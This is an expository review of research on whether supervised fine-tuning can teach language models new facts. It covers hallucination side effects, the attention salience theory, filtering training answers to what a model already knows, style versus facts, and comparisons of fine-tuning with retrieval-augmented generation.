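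SFT did less damage with ordinary instruction data. After SFT on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset, the smallest Qwen model was 2.6 points less accurate on separate factual questions than the pretrained model. With self-distillation, it was 3.1 points more accurate than the pretrained model.

In an experiment with invented names, teaching the model that "Bergadena", a plausible name for a city, is in Greece led to errors about real cities such as Milan. Random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. The paper concludes that new facts interfere with old ones when the model represents their subjects in similar ways. This counts against the conjecture that the model simply learns a habit of guessing, since such a habit should not depend on what the names look like. But a model could learn to guess only about names that look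 like random identifiers, so the experiment doesn't rule the conjecture out.

### Facts the model has seen but barely knows

A fact can be hard for a model to produce even though it appeared in pretraining. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, studied SFT on such facts. They pretrained small models on artificial facts, so they knew the models had seen them all. Some facts appeared far more often than others. Models fine-tuned on questions about the rarest facts answered other questions less accurately than models fine-tuned on questions about the most common facts. The gap shrank when pretraining lasted longer.

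Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much weight to give each earlier token. Asked for a person's occupation, a model can use what it has stored about that person, or it can take a shortcut and give a common occupation such as "actor". Ghosal and colleagues analyse the choice in a model with a single attention layer, where the input is one token for the subject *s* and one for the type of question *p*. The score for an answer *a* is then

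$$\text{score}(a) = \alpha\,S(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\,R(p,a)$$

where α is the share of attention on the subject, *S* is how strongly the subject points to the answer, and *R* is how strongly the type of question does. They call *S* for the correct answer the fact's salience, and prove that it grows with the number of times the fact appears in pretraining.

Suppose a little-known botanist's name gives "botanist" a score of 2, the occupation question gives "actor" a score of 1, and all other scores are zero. If attention is split evenly between the name and the question, the weighted scores are 1.0 for "botanist" and 0.5 for "actor". If the name's share falls to 0.3, "actor" leads by 0.7 to 0.6, although the model still stores the right answer. For a famous botanist whose name gives "botanist" a score of 6, the same shift leaves "botanist" ahead by 1.8 to 0.7.

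SFT moves attention towards whichever token better predicts the target answer. This is usually the subject if the fact is well known, but it may be the token that indicates the type of question if the fact is little known. Other questions share that token, so the shift affects them too, and answers about low-salience facts get worse first.

To test this on a real model, Ghosal and colleagues took questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were "USA", "soccer" and "actor". They made one training set from the more popular subjects and another from the more obscure ones, with the same three answers in both. They then tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on questions with other answers. It scored 44.5% after training on the popular subjects and 37.4% after training on the obscure ones, compared with 20.1% without fine-tuning. The model trained on obscure subjects also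 paid less attention to the subject's name, as the theory predicts, though this doesn't prove that the lower attention caused the errors.

The effect also appeared in ordinary datasets. On history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, the Llama model scored 61.4% after training on the half of the data it knew best and 55.6% after training on the other half. It scored 58.8% after training on both halves, so adding the less familiar half lowered the score.

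One result from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* fits the attention theory poorly. When only the attention layers could change, SFT on the half-unknown mixture left accuracy on the test facts at 93.1%, compared with 78.0% when all the weights could change. If shifts in attention were the main cause, training only the attention layers should have lowered accuracy more. However, half of the training facts were well known, and according to Ghosal and colleagues, training on such facts pulls attention back to the subject. The test also covered only well-known facts, which are the least vulnerable under their theory.

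### When more examples make the answers worse

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, varied both the amount of training data and how well the model already knew it. They ran SFT for one epoch on five Llama models, using questions about places from EntityQuestions. To grade a model's knowledge, they asked it to complete each fact ten times in each of 21 wordings, so their grades depend less on any single wording than SliCK's do.

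They report that models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than models trained on 240. The exact figure is a fall of 13.69 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, and it appears to come from comparing 1,920 unknown examples with 240 partly known ones. When both sets contained unknown examples, the fall was 8.86 points. Another set of results for the same model shows how much the score depends on the type of example. The scores are averages over five groups of test questions, from unknown to well known.

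| Share of completions right before SFT | Score after 240 examples | Score after 1,920 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 45.0% |
| Up to 25% | 58.0% | 52.4% |
| 25% to 50% | 59.3% | 58.8% |
| 50% to 75% | 59.1% | 57.7% |
| Over 75% | 54.0% | 55.2% |

Fine-tuning on more data did serious harm only when the model knew the answers poorly or not at all. When the data covered the facts it knew best, the larger set worked slightly better.

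After training on the 1,920 unknown examples, the model could answer only 16.6% of them, so Ye and colleagues provide even less evidence than Gekhman and colleagues about what happens to a new fact once a model has fitted it. The damage also seems large for so little fitting, since Gekhman and colleagues' equation would predict a loss of only about 1.4 points. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which gives well-known facts more weight than they would get by number alone.

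Ye and colleagues then undid some of the training by restoring the 20% of weights that had changed most, relative to their original values, to their pretrained values. This raised the score of the model trained on unknown facts from 45.0% to 54.8%, while the share of training questions it answered fell only from 16.6% to 15.2%. Much of the change in the weights was evidently unnecessary for fitting these facts. They say that up to 90% of the updates do not add knowledge, but this figure depends on measuring change in relative terms, which exaggerates changes to weights that were close to zero.

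*Learning or Self-Aligning?* (Ren, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studied similar questions. According to Gekhman and colleagues, it used multiple-choice questions, fairly short training runs, and training sets in which the model knew either all of the answers or none of them. They say its results agree with theirs, but the agreement is about the side effect, not the recall of new facts.

### Keeping the training answers within the model's knowledge

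If unknown answers do harm, developers can try to remove them before SFT. Ordinary training answers are harder to filter than short factual ones, because a single answer may mix known and unknown claims. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared four methods, which they call knowledge-aligned SFT:

- **FLAME** replaces the target answer with one that the pretrained model wrote itself, if the question calls for factual knowledge.
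- **UNIT<sub>cut</sub>** removes claims to which the pretrained model gives a low probability.
- **Evidence Rewrite** also starts from the model's own answer, but keeps only claims that Wikipedia supports.
- **Recall Rewrite** breaks the original answer into claims and asks the pretrained model five questions about each, twice. It keeps a claim if at least two questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce one that contradicts it. Another model then rewrites the answer without the rejected claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

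Becker and colleagues applied all four to 3,468 conversations from the Open Assistant dataset and trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 on the results. They asked the model to describe 500 varied entities (the WildHalu benchmark) and to write biographies of 500 people, and checked its claims automatically against Google search results or Wikipedia.

| Training | WildHalu: claims supported | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: number of supported claims | Biographies: refusals |
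|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 76.6% | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNIT<sub>cut</sub> | 81.2% | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite gave the most reliable answers, but the model refused to write half of the biographies. Its biographies contained about 2,000 unsupported claims, compared with 9,000 for standard SFT, but only half as many supported claims. UNIT<sub>cut</sub> removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones, which may be a better tradeoff for many uses. FLAME didn't help, probably because the pretrained model's own answers contain errors too. Recall Rewrite also did far better than the other methods on Becker and colleagues' combined score (76.4% on biographies, against 34.1% for standard SFT), but this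 score counts every refusal as fully correct.

Recall Rewrite also worked on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, where the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 37.3% to 47.3% and refusals rose from 3 to 120. It slightly lowered Qwen's average on four general benchmarks, from 69.8% to 68.9%, partly because Qwen refused 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

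The comparison between methods can't show that unknown claims caused the errors, because the methods also changed the length of the answers and the number of refusals. Becker and colleagues built three more training sets from the same prompts, each with 302 refusals, in which 100%, 50% or none of the factual claims were known. Models trained on these sets wrote biographies in which 51.8%, 39.5% and 39.1% of the claims were supported, respectively. This confirms that known claims help, but the half-known set was hardly better than the unknown one, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a linear effect. The three models also refused 214, 13 and 4 times in the biography test. Perhaps a model can learn when to refuse only if its other training answers stay within what it knows.

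These methods also discard true information. One training answer said dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The pretrained Qwen model always answered 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so Recall Rewrite deleted the correct figure. Becker and colleagues regard SFT as a poor way to add knowledge, but they didn't test whether training on the original answer would have corrected the model's mistake.

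## Is a fact harder to teach than a writing style?

Model providers usually advise developers to use SFT for style and to supply facts in some other way. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) recommends SFT for customising tone, producing a set format and emphasising what a model already knows. It lists "Adding entirely new knowledge" as a poor use and suggests retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant passages and places them in the prompt. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to a service the company is winding down, suggests starting with 50 examples. All 50 can demonstrate the same tone, but at one fact per example they cover only 50 facts. Microsoft's *Fine-tuning overview*, however, also recommends fine-tuning for fields where specialist knowledge matters, such as medicine and law.

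### Ten tones and 259 articles

In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 models to test the assumption behind this advice, starting with a typical example of each use.

To teach tone, Zhao and colleagues took 1,500 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot and rewrote the chatbot's replies in ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic and melancholic. They then ran SFT on Gemini 1.5 Pro separately for each tone, using 500 to 700 exchanges each time. The ten resulting models replied to the same new prompts, and another model matched 96.3% of the replies to the correct tone. Random matching would get 10% right on average, although Zhao and colleagues put chance at 30%.

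The judge matched all ten replies correctly in 94.7% of cases. Its overall score was 96.3%, so in the remaining cases it must have got about seven of the ten wrong on average. These errors look more like occasional mix-ups by the judge than a sign that a few tones were hard to tell apart.

To teach facts, they trained the same model on the full text of 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, which was after its original training data ended. They then asked it about three to five facts from each article, such as the heat index that Iba in the Philippines recorded on 28 April 2024 (53 °C). The model answered 11% of the questions correctly.

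Both experiments used LoRA for 40 epochs, but they differed in much more than whether they taught a style or facts. The tone models were trained on conversations and tested on continuing similar ones, whereas the fact model was trained on documents and tested on answering questions. The fact model also had to learn hundreds of facts, many of them numbers, instead of one tone. The 11% result is therefore a poor guide to what SFT on question-and-answer pairs would have achieved.

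### Changing one factor at a time

To separate these differences, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned nearly 700 models, varying the training data, and gave each model six tests. They count each combination of model and test as one experiment, for a total of more than 4,000.

| Factor | Variations |
|---|---|
| Number of facts | 20, 200 or about 4,000 |
| Content | Numerical, categorical or emotional |
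| Subject | A real entity, a fictional entity or a persona for the model to adopt |
| Training format | Question-and-answer pairs, longer conversations, role play, reasoning problems or articles |
| Test | Direct questions, conversational questions, role play, filling a blank in an article, completing a sentence in an article or reasoning problems |

The researchers invented the facts, even when the subject was real. They wrote them in incompatible pairs, such as a referee who issued 317 yellow cards or 305, and picked one of each pair at random. Each fact got about 10,000 characters of training text in every format, so a set of 20 facts came to about 777 question-and-answer pairs, 340 reasoning problems or 100 articles. The articles were replies to requests such as "Tell me about encountering *Ephedra khinganica*", which makes this SFT with very long answers rather than continued pretraining.

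Zhao and colleagues kept only test questions that a model could answer reliably when the facts were in its prompt, so poor scores are unlikely to have come from badly written questions. On reasoning problems, though, the facts in the prompt may also have hinted at which fact to use.

Question-and-answer pairs were the best or nearly the best training format for every test except reasoning problems. Training on articles led to low scores on every test, especially direct questions. Models generally did better when the test resembled the training data, but this can't explain why articles did poorly, because question-and-answer pairs worked better even when the test was to fill in a blank in an article.

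*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) warns that SFT on question-and-answer pairs can raise scores by teaching the answer format as well as the facts. Learning the format does not easily explain the advantage on article tests. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model trained on a fact in the middle of a long text has trouble recalling it when asked directly.

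*Data Doping or True Intelligence?* (2025) also found that format had a large effect, even when the factual content was the same. Its models retained 48% of the facts after fine-tuning on questions and fill-in-the-blank exercises, but only 17% after translation exercises and 20% after exercises in converting text to JSON, a structured data format. Translation was probably less effective because the prompt already contains the fact, so the model can produce the target answer by copying from the prompt without storing the fact.

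Reasoning problems included the fact as a step toward the answer. In one, the user asks how many members of parliament a diplomat in Australia might expect to meet in a four-year term. The reply says that an invented High Commissioner, Brenton Browder, met 107 and bases an estimate on that number. Models trained on such problems were comparatively bad at answering direct questions about the facts. They did better on new reasoning problems than models trained in other formats, but scores on these problems were low for every format.

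Numerical facts were consistently harder to teach than categorical ones, and the gap was especially large after training on articles. Emotional facts, such as how a baker feels when her dough rises, were usually at least as easy to teach as categorical ones. Wrong numbers nearly always had the right order of magnitude but weren't close to the right answer. For example, one model gave 912 instead of 578 as the number of donors to a campaign.

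Zhao and colleagues have no convincing explanation for why numbers are hard to learn. Numbers may be hard because each has more plausible alternatives, so training has to supply more information. If a model has learned only that the answer has three digits, 900 possibilities remain, and choosing one takes nearly 10 bits. The grading may also contribute, because a judge can accept a loosely worded description of a feeling but not a number that is slightly wrong.

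Accuracy fell roughly as a power law as the number of facts rose from 20 to about 4,000, even though the amount of training text grew in proportion. The decline is more reliable than the power law, because the researchers tested only three dataset sizes and trained only once on each of the larger datasets. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports a related problem in models trained on facts about new individuals. The models' knowledge of individuals from pretraining collapsed within a few hundred steps, and more severely when there were more new individuals. The models began to learn the new facts only after longer training.

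Facts about a persona the model was supposed to adopt were not significantly easier to teach than facts about real or fictional entities.

### A difference of degree

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the division between customising a model and teaching it facts is "a distinction without a difference". They describe a series of small steps from one to the other. A model could learn to write in British English, then to write as if it were British, then to play an athlete who competes for England at the World Cup, and finally to act as if England had won the World Cup in 2025. The last step is hard to distinguish from learning a fact.

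On this view, a tone is easy to teach because it contains little information and every training example shows it. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a tone contains about 5 bits, and choosing one of ten tones takes only log<sub>2</sub> 10, or 3.3 bits. Twenty arbitrary three-digit numbers take about 200 bits. The tone and the numbers differ even more in how often the training data repeats them.

| What the model had to learn | Examples that show it, per epoch | Epochs | Total |
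|---|---|---|---|
| A tone | 500–700 | 40 | 20,000–28,000 |
| One of 20 facts, from question-and-answer pairs | About 39 | 100 | About 3,900 |
| A fact from the 259 Wikipedia articles | Perhaps 1 | 40 | About 40 |

The figures for facts are rough because they assume that the 777 pairs cover the 20 facts equally, and that only one Wikipedia article states each fact, once. But even if they are off by several times, the model saw far less of each Wikipedia fact than of each tone. More exposure also helps in continued pretraining. According to *SPA* (2026), raising the number of rewritten samples per passage from 5 to 27 increased accuracy on questions about 200 passages from 58.2% to 70.74%.

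But repetition can't be the whole explanation. One of the training articles that Zhao and colleagues print fits more than a dozen facts about a shrub into two paragraphs. If the others are similar, each of the 20 facts appeared in most of the 100 articles, more often than in the question-and-answer pairs. The articles still taught the facts less well than the pairs did. Repetition also doesn't easily explain why accuracy fell when the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, because the amount of text per fact stayed the same.

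The comparison of subjects supports the claim less than it may seem to. One persona is Leif, a park ranger who knows over 750 miles of trails in Yosemite. The number of miles is as much a fact as the number of yellow cards a referee issued, and a model could learn it without changing how it writes. The result suggests that it doesn't matter whom a fact is about, but not that a fact is as easy to teach as a tone. A direct test would compare one tone with one fact, shown equally often, but the smallest sets in the experiment contained 20 facts.

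As the program-length account implies, each unrelated fact adds to what the model has to learn, whereas a single tone applies to every reply. This doesn't make any single fact harder to teach than a tone, but developers who want to add knowledge usually have many facts to add. The providers' advice therefore seems sound for a large database but too pessimistic for a few dozen facts, each taught with many question-and-answer pairs.

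The poor scores on reasoning problems don't establish whether facts are fundamentally different from styles. The tone test only required the models to keep writing as they had in training, so the closest factual test is a direct question about a fact. A style test comparable to the reasoning problems might require the melancholic model to describe its own tone or predict how readers would react to it.

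### Measuring topic, style and fact separately

In *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, Zhang and Wu (2024) measured how quickly a model learns style and facts from the same texts. They continued pretraining GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2 on up to a million biomedical abstracts, and did not use SFT.

They had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts several times, changing only the topic, the style or the facts each time. An abstract on a rare tumour, for example, became a chatty explanation of the same tumour, a passage about financial fraud with the same structure, or an abstract about a made-up disease. For *N* pairs of texts that differ only in style, they estimated the model's preference for style A over style B as the average difference in log probability:

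$$\log \frac{p(\text{style}_A \mid \text{topic})}{p(\text{style}_B \mid \text{topic})} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log p(x_i^A) - \log p(x_i^B)\right]$$

The same calculation works for topics and for true and altered facts. Suppose training raises the log probability of an academic abstract from −300 to −270 and lowers that of its casual version from −320 to −330. The preference for academic style grows from 20 to 60. If the log probability of the version with altered facts rises from −310 to −285, the preference for the true facts grows only from 10 to 15. In this invented case, the model predicts the abstract much better mainly because it now assigns a higher probability to academic prose.

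Zhang and Wu found that shifts towards biomedical topics and academic style accounted for most of their models' improvement on biomedical abstracts and most of their decline on ordinary web text. These shifts were strongest in the first ten tokens of a text, where the models learned them from 1,000 to 10,000 documents. The models' preference for true facts grew slowly and steadily, and by similar amounts throughout the text.

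The training settings also affected the two kinds of learning differently. A higher learning rate, which makes each update to the weights larger, strengthened the shifts in topic and style but did not speed up the learning of facts. When Zhang and Wu used LoRA to train 0.02% of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights, the model learned topic and style about as well as it did with full fine-tuning. With large amounts of training data, however, it learned the facts much less well than with full fine-tuning.

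This fits the view that a style takes much less information than a set of facts. But facts contribute little to the total change partly because few words in an abstract carry them. Lin and colleagues' token counts have the same weakness. The measure also tests recognition of a fact rather than recall.

Accuracy fell as Zhao and colleagues added facts. Interference between the facts is a more plausible cause than a lack of storage space, though the experiment doesn't test for this. All their models used LoRA, which limits how much a model can store, but the limit probably didn't matter here because 4,000 short facts need very little space.

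### Commercial services and newer models

An earlier study, *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), had less promising results teaching facts with SFT, particularly on Gemini. It used the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google sold to developers, with default settings except for the number of epochs. It trained five models for up to 30 epochs on question-and-answer pairs about news from September 2024 and about invented people. The table shows the best accuracy at any training length.

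| Model | News: trained question | News: reworded | News: date changed | Invented people: trained question | Invented people: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 98% | 4% | 100% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 66% | 10% | 99% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 56% | 6% | 91% | 19% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6% | 0% | 2% | 5% | 1% |

The OpenAI models memorized nearly all the facts, but only GPT-4o mini could reliably recall them when the questions were reworded. The reworded news questions also came with different instructions, which may have lowered the scores. For the changed-date test, Wu and colleagues moved the event in each question to a future year, so the models should have declined to answer, but they rarely did. After learning that the temperature at Dodger Stadium was 103 °F at the start of a baseball game in September 2024,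 one model gave the same temperature for the same day in 2030. The models had evidently linked the answer to most of the words in the question but not to the date.

Replacing facts that the models already knew was harder than adding new ones. After SFT on invented names for functions and classes in a software library, the OpenAI models used the new names correctly in only 10% of coding questions on average. After SFT on updated medical guidelines, they answered 40% of questions about patients correctly.

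Wu and colleagues also tried presenting the news as sentences with the answer blanked out for the model to fill in, and as whole statements for the model to give as its reply. Neither worked as well as direct question-and-answer pairs, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' results.

Zhao and colleagues taught facts to the same two Gemini 1.5 models using more epochs and far more examples per fact, so the near-zero scores can't reflect a general inability to learn facts. Wu and colleagues report that Gemini mostly kept replying that it knew of no such person, and they suggest that Google's fine-tuning method was too weak to overcome the model's earlier training to refuse.

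More recent models still gain some knowledge from SFT, but their other abilities often get much worse. *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3 on specialist domain knowledge, instruction following (IFEval) and general knowledge (MMLU), before and after standard SFT.

| Model | Domain test | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 38.5% → 48.7% | 87.6% → 56.4% | 65.3% → 14.0% |
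| Qwen3 14B | 40.4% → 54.8% | 90.0% → 62.9% | 72.5% → 54.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 47.2% → 56.4% | 87.5% → 58.5% | 74.8% → 44.0% |

Domain scores rose by 9 to 14 points, with no clear advantage for the largest model, while instruction-following scores fell by about 30 points. The smallest model scored 14.0% on MMLU, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, probably because it gave many answers in a form that the scoring did not accept. The fall in its score therefore probably exaggerates how much knowledge it lost. As in Zhang and Wu's experiment, the training seems to have changed how the models write at least as much as what they know.

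A model can learn the facts with less of this damage. With the staged method that *Inject, Align, Recover* proposes, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.8% on the domain test and 74.5% on MMLU, almost the same as its original MMLU score, but its IFEval score recovered only to 67.0%.

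## How does fine-tuning compare with supplying the text at question time?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies relevant text with each question, so the model only has to read the answer, not learn it in training. The best-known comparison between RAG and fine-tuning didn't include SFT, and the results of those that included it differ widely on how far SFT trails RAG. Even so, researchers often cite such comparisons as evidence that fine-tuning can't add knowledge.

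### How retrieval works

A RAG system carries out the first two of these steps once and the last two for every question:

1. It splits the documents into passages, which usually overlap so that a boundary doesn't cut a fact in half.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar vectors.
3. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, and the system finds the passages with the most similar vectors.
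4. The system puts these passages before the question in the prompt, and the language model answers.

A common way to score the similarity of a question *q* and a passage *d* is to multiply their vectors number by number and add the results:

$$S(q,d) = \sum_i q_i d_i$$

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the question "Who founded the Pellworth Observatory?" becomes (0.8, 0.6). A passage on the observatory's history, with the vector (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.96. One on its opening hours, at (1, 0), scores 0.8, and one on baking, at (−0.6, 0.8), scores 0. The system would retrieve the history passage first.

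Some systems rank passages by the words they share with the question instead. Others add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each retrieved passage and reorders the passages by relevance. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues used passages of 1,000 tokens that overlapped by 300. Their system retrieved 20 for each question and kept the best four.

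None of these steps changes the model's weights. If someone deletes the passage about the observatory's history, the model can answer no more questions about Hanna Dressel than it could before it received the passage.

### The experiment behind the common view

Ovadia and colleagues used their 910 four-option questions about events in late 2023 to compare RAG with continued pretraining. Guessing would get 25% of the questions right. They tested three models with 7 billion parameters each: Mistral, Llama 2 and Orca 2.

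Mistral answered 48.1% of the questions correctly before any further training. Continued pretraining on articles about the events raised this to 50.4%, a gain of about 21 questions. Adding ten paraphrases of the text raised it to 58.8%, probably because seeing a fact worded in different ways makes the model's recall depend less on one sentence. With RAG, which supplies retrieved text alongside the question, the original model scored 87.5%.

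Training on the articles without paraphrases lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 35.3% to 21.9%, slightly below chance. If the model had simply learned nothing from the articles, its accuracy should have stayed the same, so the training must have damaged something else, such as its ability to handle multiple-choice questions.

This is good evidence that a little continued pretraining is a poor substitute for RAG, but it isn't evidence about SFT. The test also made retrieval about as easy as it can be. The questions came from the same passages that the system could retrieve, so each had a matching passage containing the answer. Real users also ask questions that no passage answers or that need several passages.

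### Comparisons that included SFT

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, did use question-and-answer pairs. They tested 12 models, ranging from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, on three question sets that include many little-known people, places and works. To make the training data, they had a language model write questions and answers from the opening section of each subject's Wikipedia page. They then fine-tuned the models with a memory-saving version of LoRA. For RAG, they first assumed a perfect retriever that always supplied the opening section of the right page.

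The table shows the results for four of the models on one of the datasets, PopQA.

| Model | Neither | SFT only | RAG only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 small (80 million) | 2.7% | 7.3% | 47.5% | 61.4% |
| StableLM2 (1.6 billion) | 17.0% | 21.8% | 76.1% | 82.1% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 21.5% | 30.7% | 80.3% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 32.5% | 32.8% | 81.3% | 81.5% |

Across all 12 models, SFT added between 0.2 and 9.2 percentage points on PopQA, while RAG added between 45 and 67. Soudani and colleagues still conclude that fine-tuning injects knowledge. For Mistral and Llama 3, fine-tuning helped most with the least popular subjects, as one would expect if it supplied missing facts. But some of the gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form.

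A model can't learn a fact from SFT if no training question covers it, and machine-written questions often miss facts. In *Injecting New Knowledge into Large Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Mecklenburg, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured how many facts were missed when they taught GPT-4 about five sports events from 2023. They used LoRA and computed the loss only on the answers. Even when the training questions and answers were ten times as long as the source articles, about 20% of the facts had no questions, while one fact had more than 25.

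SFT came much closer to RAG in this experiment than in Soudani and colleagues' tests. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 correctly answered 6% to 24% of the questions about the five events. A training set about as long as the articles more than doubled its accuracy on every event, and larger sets raised it further. SFT never beat RAG, but its best results were within 16% of RAG's. But the test questions came from the same kind of generator as the training questions, so they probably also omitted the facts that training had missed. Mecklenburg and colleagues also saw signs that they had trained the model too little.

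Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, tested both kinds of training and RAG on the same documents. They used about 200 documents and 1,000 test questions from each of four sources (Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews). For SFT, the model generated 30 training questions per test question, using only the documents. A different model worded the test questions, so the test mostly measured recall.

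Llama 3 8B averaged 35.6% over the four sources without further training, 46.5% after continued pretraining on the documents and 80.7% after SFT. With RAG, it averaged 89.2%. SFT used many more training texts, so the comparison doesn't show that a model learns more per token from questions and answers than from documents.

Kujanpää and colleagues nearly closed the remaining gap with a method they call prompt distillation. Two copies of the model process the same question and answer. The teacher copy also has the document *c* in its prompt, and the student copy does not. Training changes the student's weights to reduce the average difference between their predictions:

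$$L = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{j=1}^{|a|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, q, a_{<j}) \,\big\|\, P_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid q, a_{<j})\big)$$

Here *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. The student therefore learns to give the same answers without the document that the teacher gives with it. Ordinary SFT raises the probability of one target token at each position, whereas distillation also trains the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to all the other tokens. The distilled Llama averaged 88.4%, almost as high as with RAG.

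### Multi-step questions about new events

Yang and colleagues report the most favourable result for SFT. They had language models write more than 10,000 four-option questions about events of 2024, each meant to require more than one fact. They then tested three 7-billion-parameter models, all trained before 2024.

| Model | Untrained | Continued pretraining | RAG | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
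| Llama 2 | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 Instruct | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

The untrained models scored much closer to chance than those in Ovadia and colleagues' study, so these questions were probably harder to guess. Continued pretraining again helped only a little. SFT beat RAG by 13 to 16 points. This looks like strong evidence that models can learn new facts from SFT and use them.

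However, SFT also taught the models how to take the test. Yang and colleagues added a new output layer that chose among the options, and trained the models to choose correctly. The RAG models got only three worked examples in the prompt. SFT could therefore have taught the models to spot features that machine-written correct answers tend to share, such as being more specific than the wrong ones. Different language models wrote the training and test questions (DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4), but both worked from the same short extracts, so some test questions may have closely resembled training questions.

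Results on a second dataset suggest that these advantages were large. QASC contains school science questions with eight options, and the models probably learned many of the relevant facts in pretraining. On its physics questions, SFT raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.4% to 80.6%, compared with 63.4% for RAG. SFT added these 45 points without having to supply events from after the cutoff, so much of the 54-point gain on the 2024 questions could also come from learning the task. Researchers could separate learning the task from learning new facts by fine-tuning a model on questions about some events and testing it on others.

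The questions may also have required less reasoning than "multi-step" implies. The language models wrote each one from an extract of only 200 tokens, so a single retrieved passage could contain everything needed to answer it.

### What RAG's lead measures

One way to compare these experiments is to ask how much of RAG's improvement the training achieved:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{trained} - \text{untrained}}{\text{RAG} - \text{untrained}}$$

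A share of 0% means that training didn't help, and 100% means that it helped as much as RAG.

| Experiment | Training | Share of RAG's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues, Mistral | Continued pretraining on articles | 6% |
| Ovadia and colleagues, Mistral | The same, with ten paraphrases | 27% |
| Yang and colleagues, Mistral | Continued pretraining | 12% |
| Yang and colleagues, Mistral | SFT with a new output layer | 142% |
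| Soudani and colleagues, Mistral on PopQA | SFT | 16% |
| Kujanpää and colleagues, Llama 3 | Continued pretraining | 20% |
| Kujanpää and colleagues, Llama 3 | SFT | 84% |
| Kujanpää and colleagues, Llama 3 | Prompt distillation | 99% |

The experiments used different questions and retrievers, and the shares include any gain from learning the answer format, so small differences between shares mean little. But the shares range from 6% to 142%, which is hard to explain if RAG's lead reflects a fixed limit on what training can teach. The amount and kind of training seem to matter more.

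More training can narrow the gap further. Kujanpää and colleagues found that SFT with about 200 training questions per test question matched prompt distillation with 30. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models on machine-written documents mixed with questions and answers, packed together as in pretraining. This training beat RAG in five of six combinations of model and subject area. After training on up to 700 million tokens, about 400 times the length of a set of stories, an 8-billion-parameter Llama answered 68.2% of questions about the stories correctly, compared with 65.3% for the original model with RAG.

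RAG's main advantage is therefore that it takes less effort to reach a given accuracy. Preparing a few hundred documents for retrieval takes little more than splitting and embedding them, whereas Kujanpää and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model for 24 hours on each set of about 200 documents. Fine-tuning can also damage other abilities. After SFT, the model's average score on six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 38.3% to 31.9%. RAG can't cause this kind of damage because it doesn't change the weights.

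But RAG uses extra resources for every question. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) mentions the storage for the passages, the longer prompts and the slower answers. Han and colleagues' most compute-intensive run took about 1.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> arithmetic operations, including writing the training text with a larger model. They assume that a model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token. For an 8-billion-parameter model, four retrieved passages of 1,000 tokens would then add about 6.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations to each question. Leaving out the search, these added operations would equal the total for training after about 2 million questions, provided the documents didn't change in the meantime.

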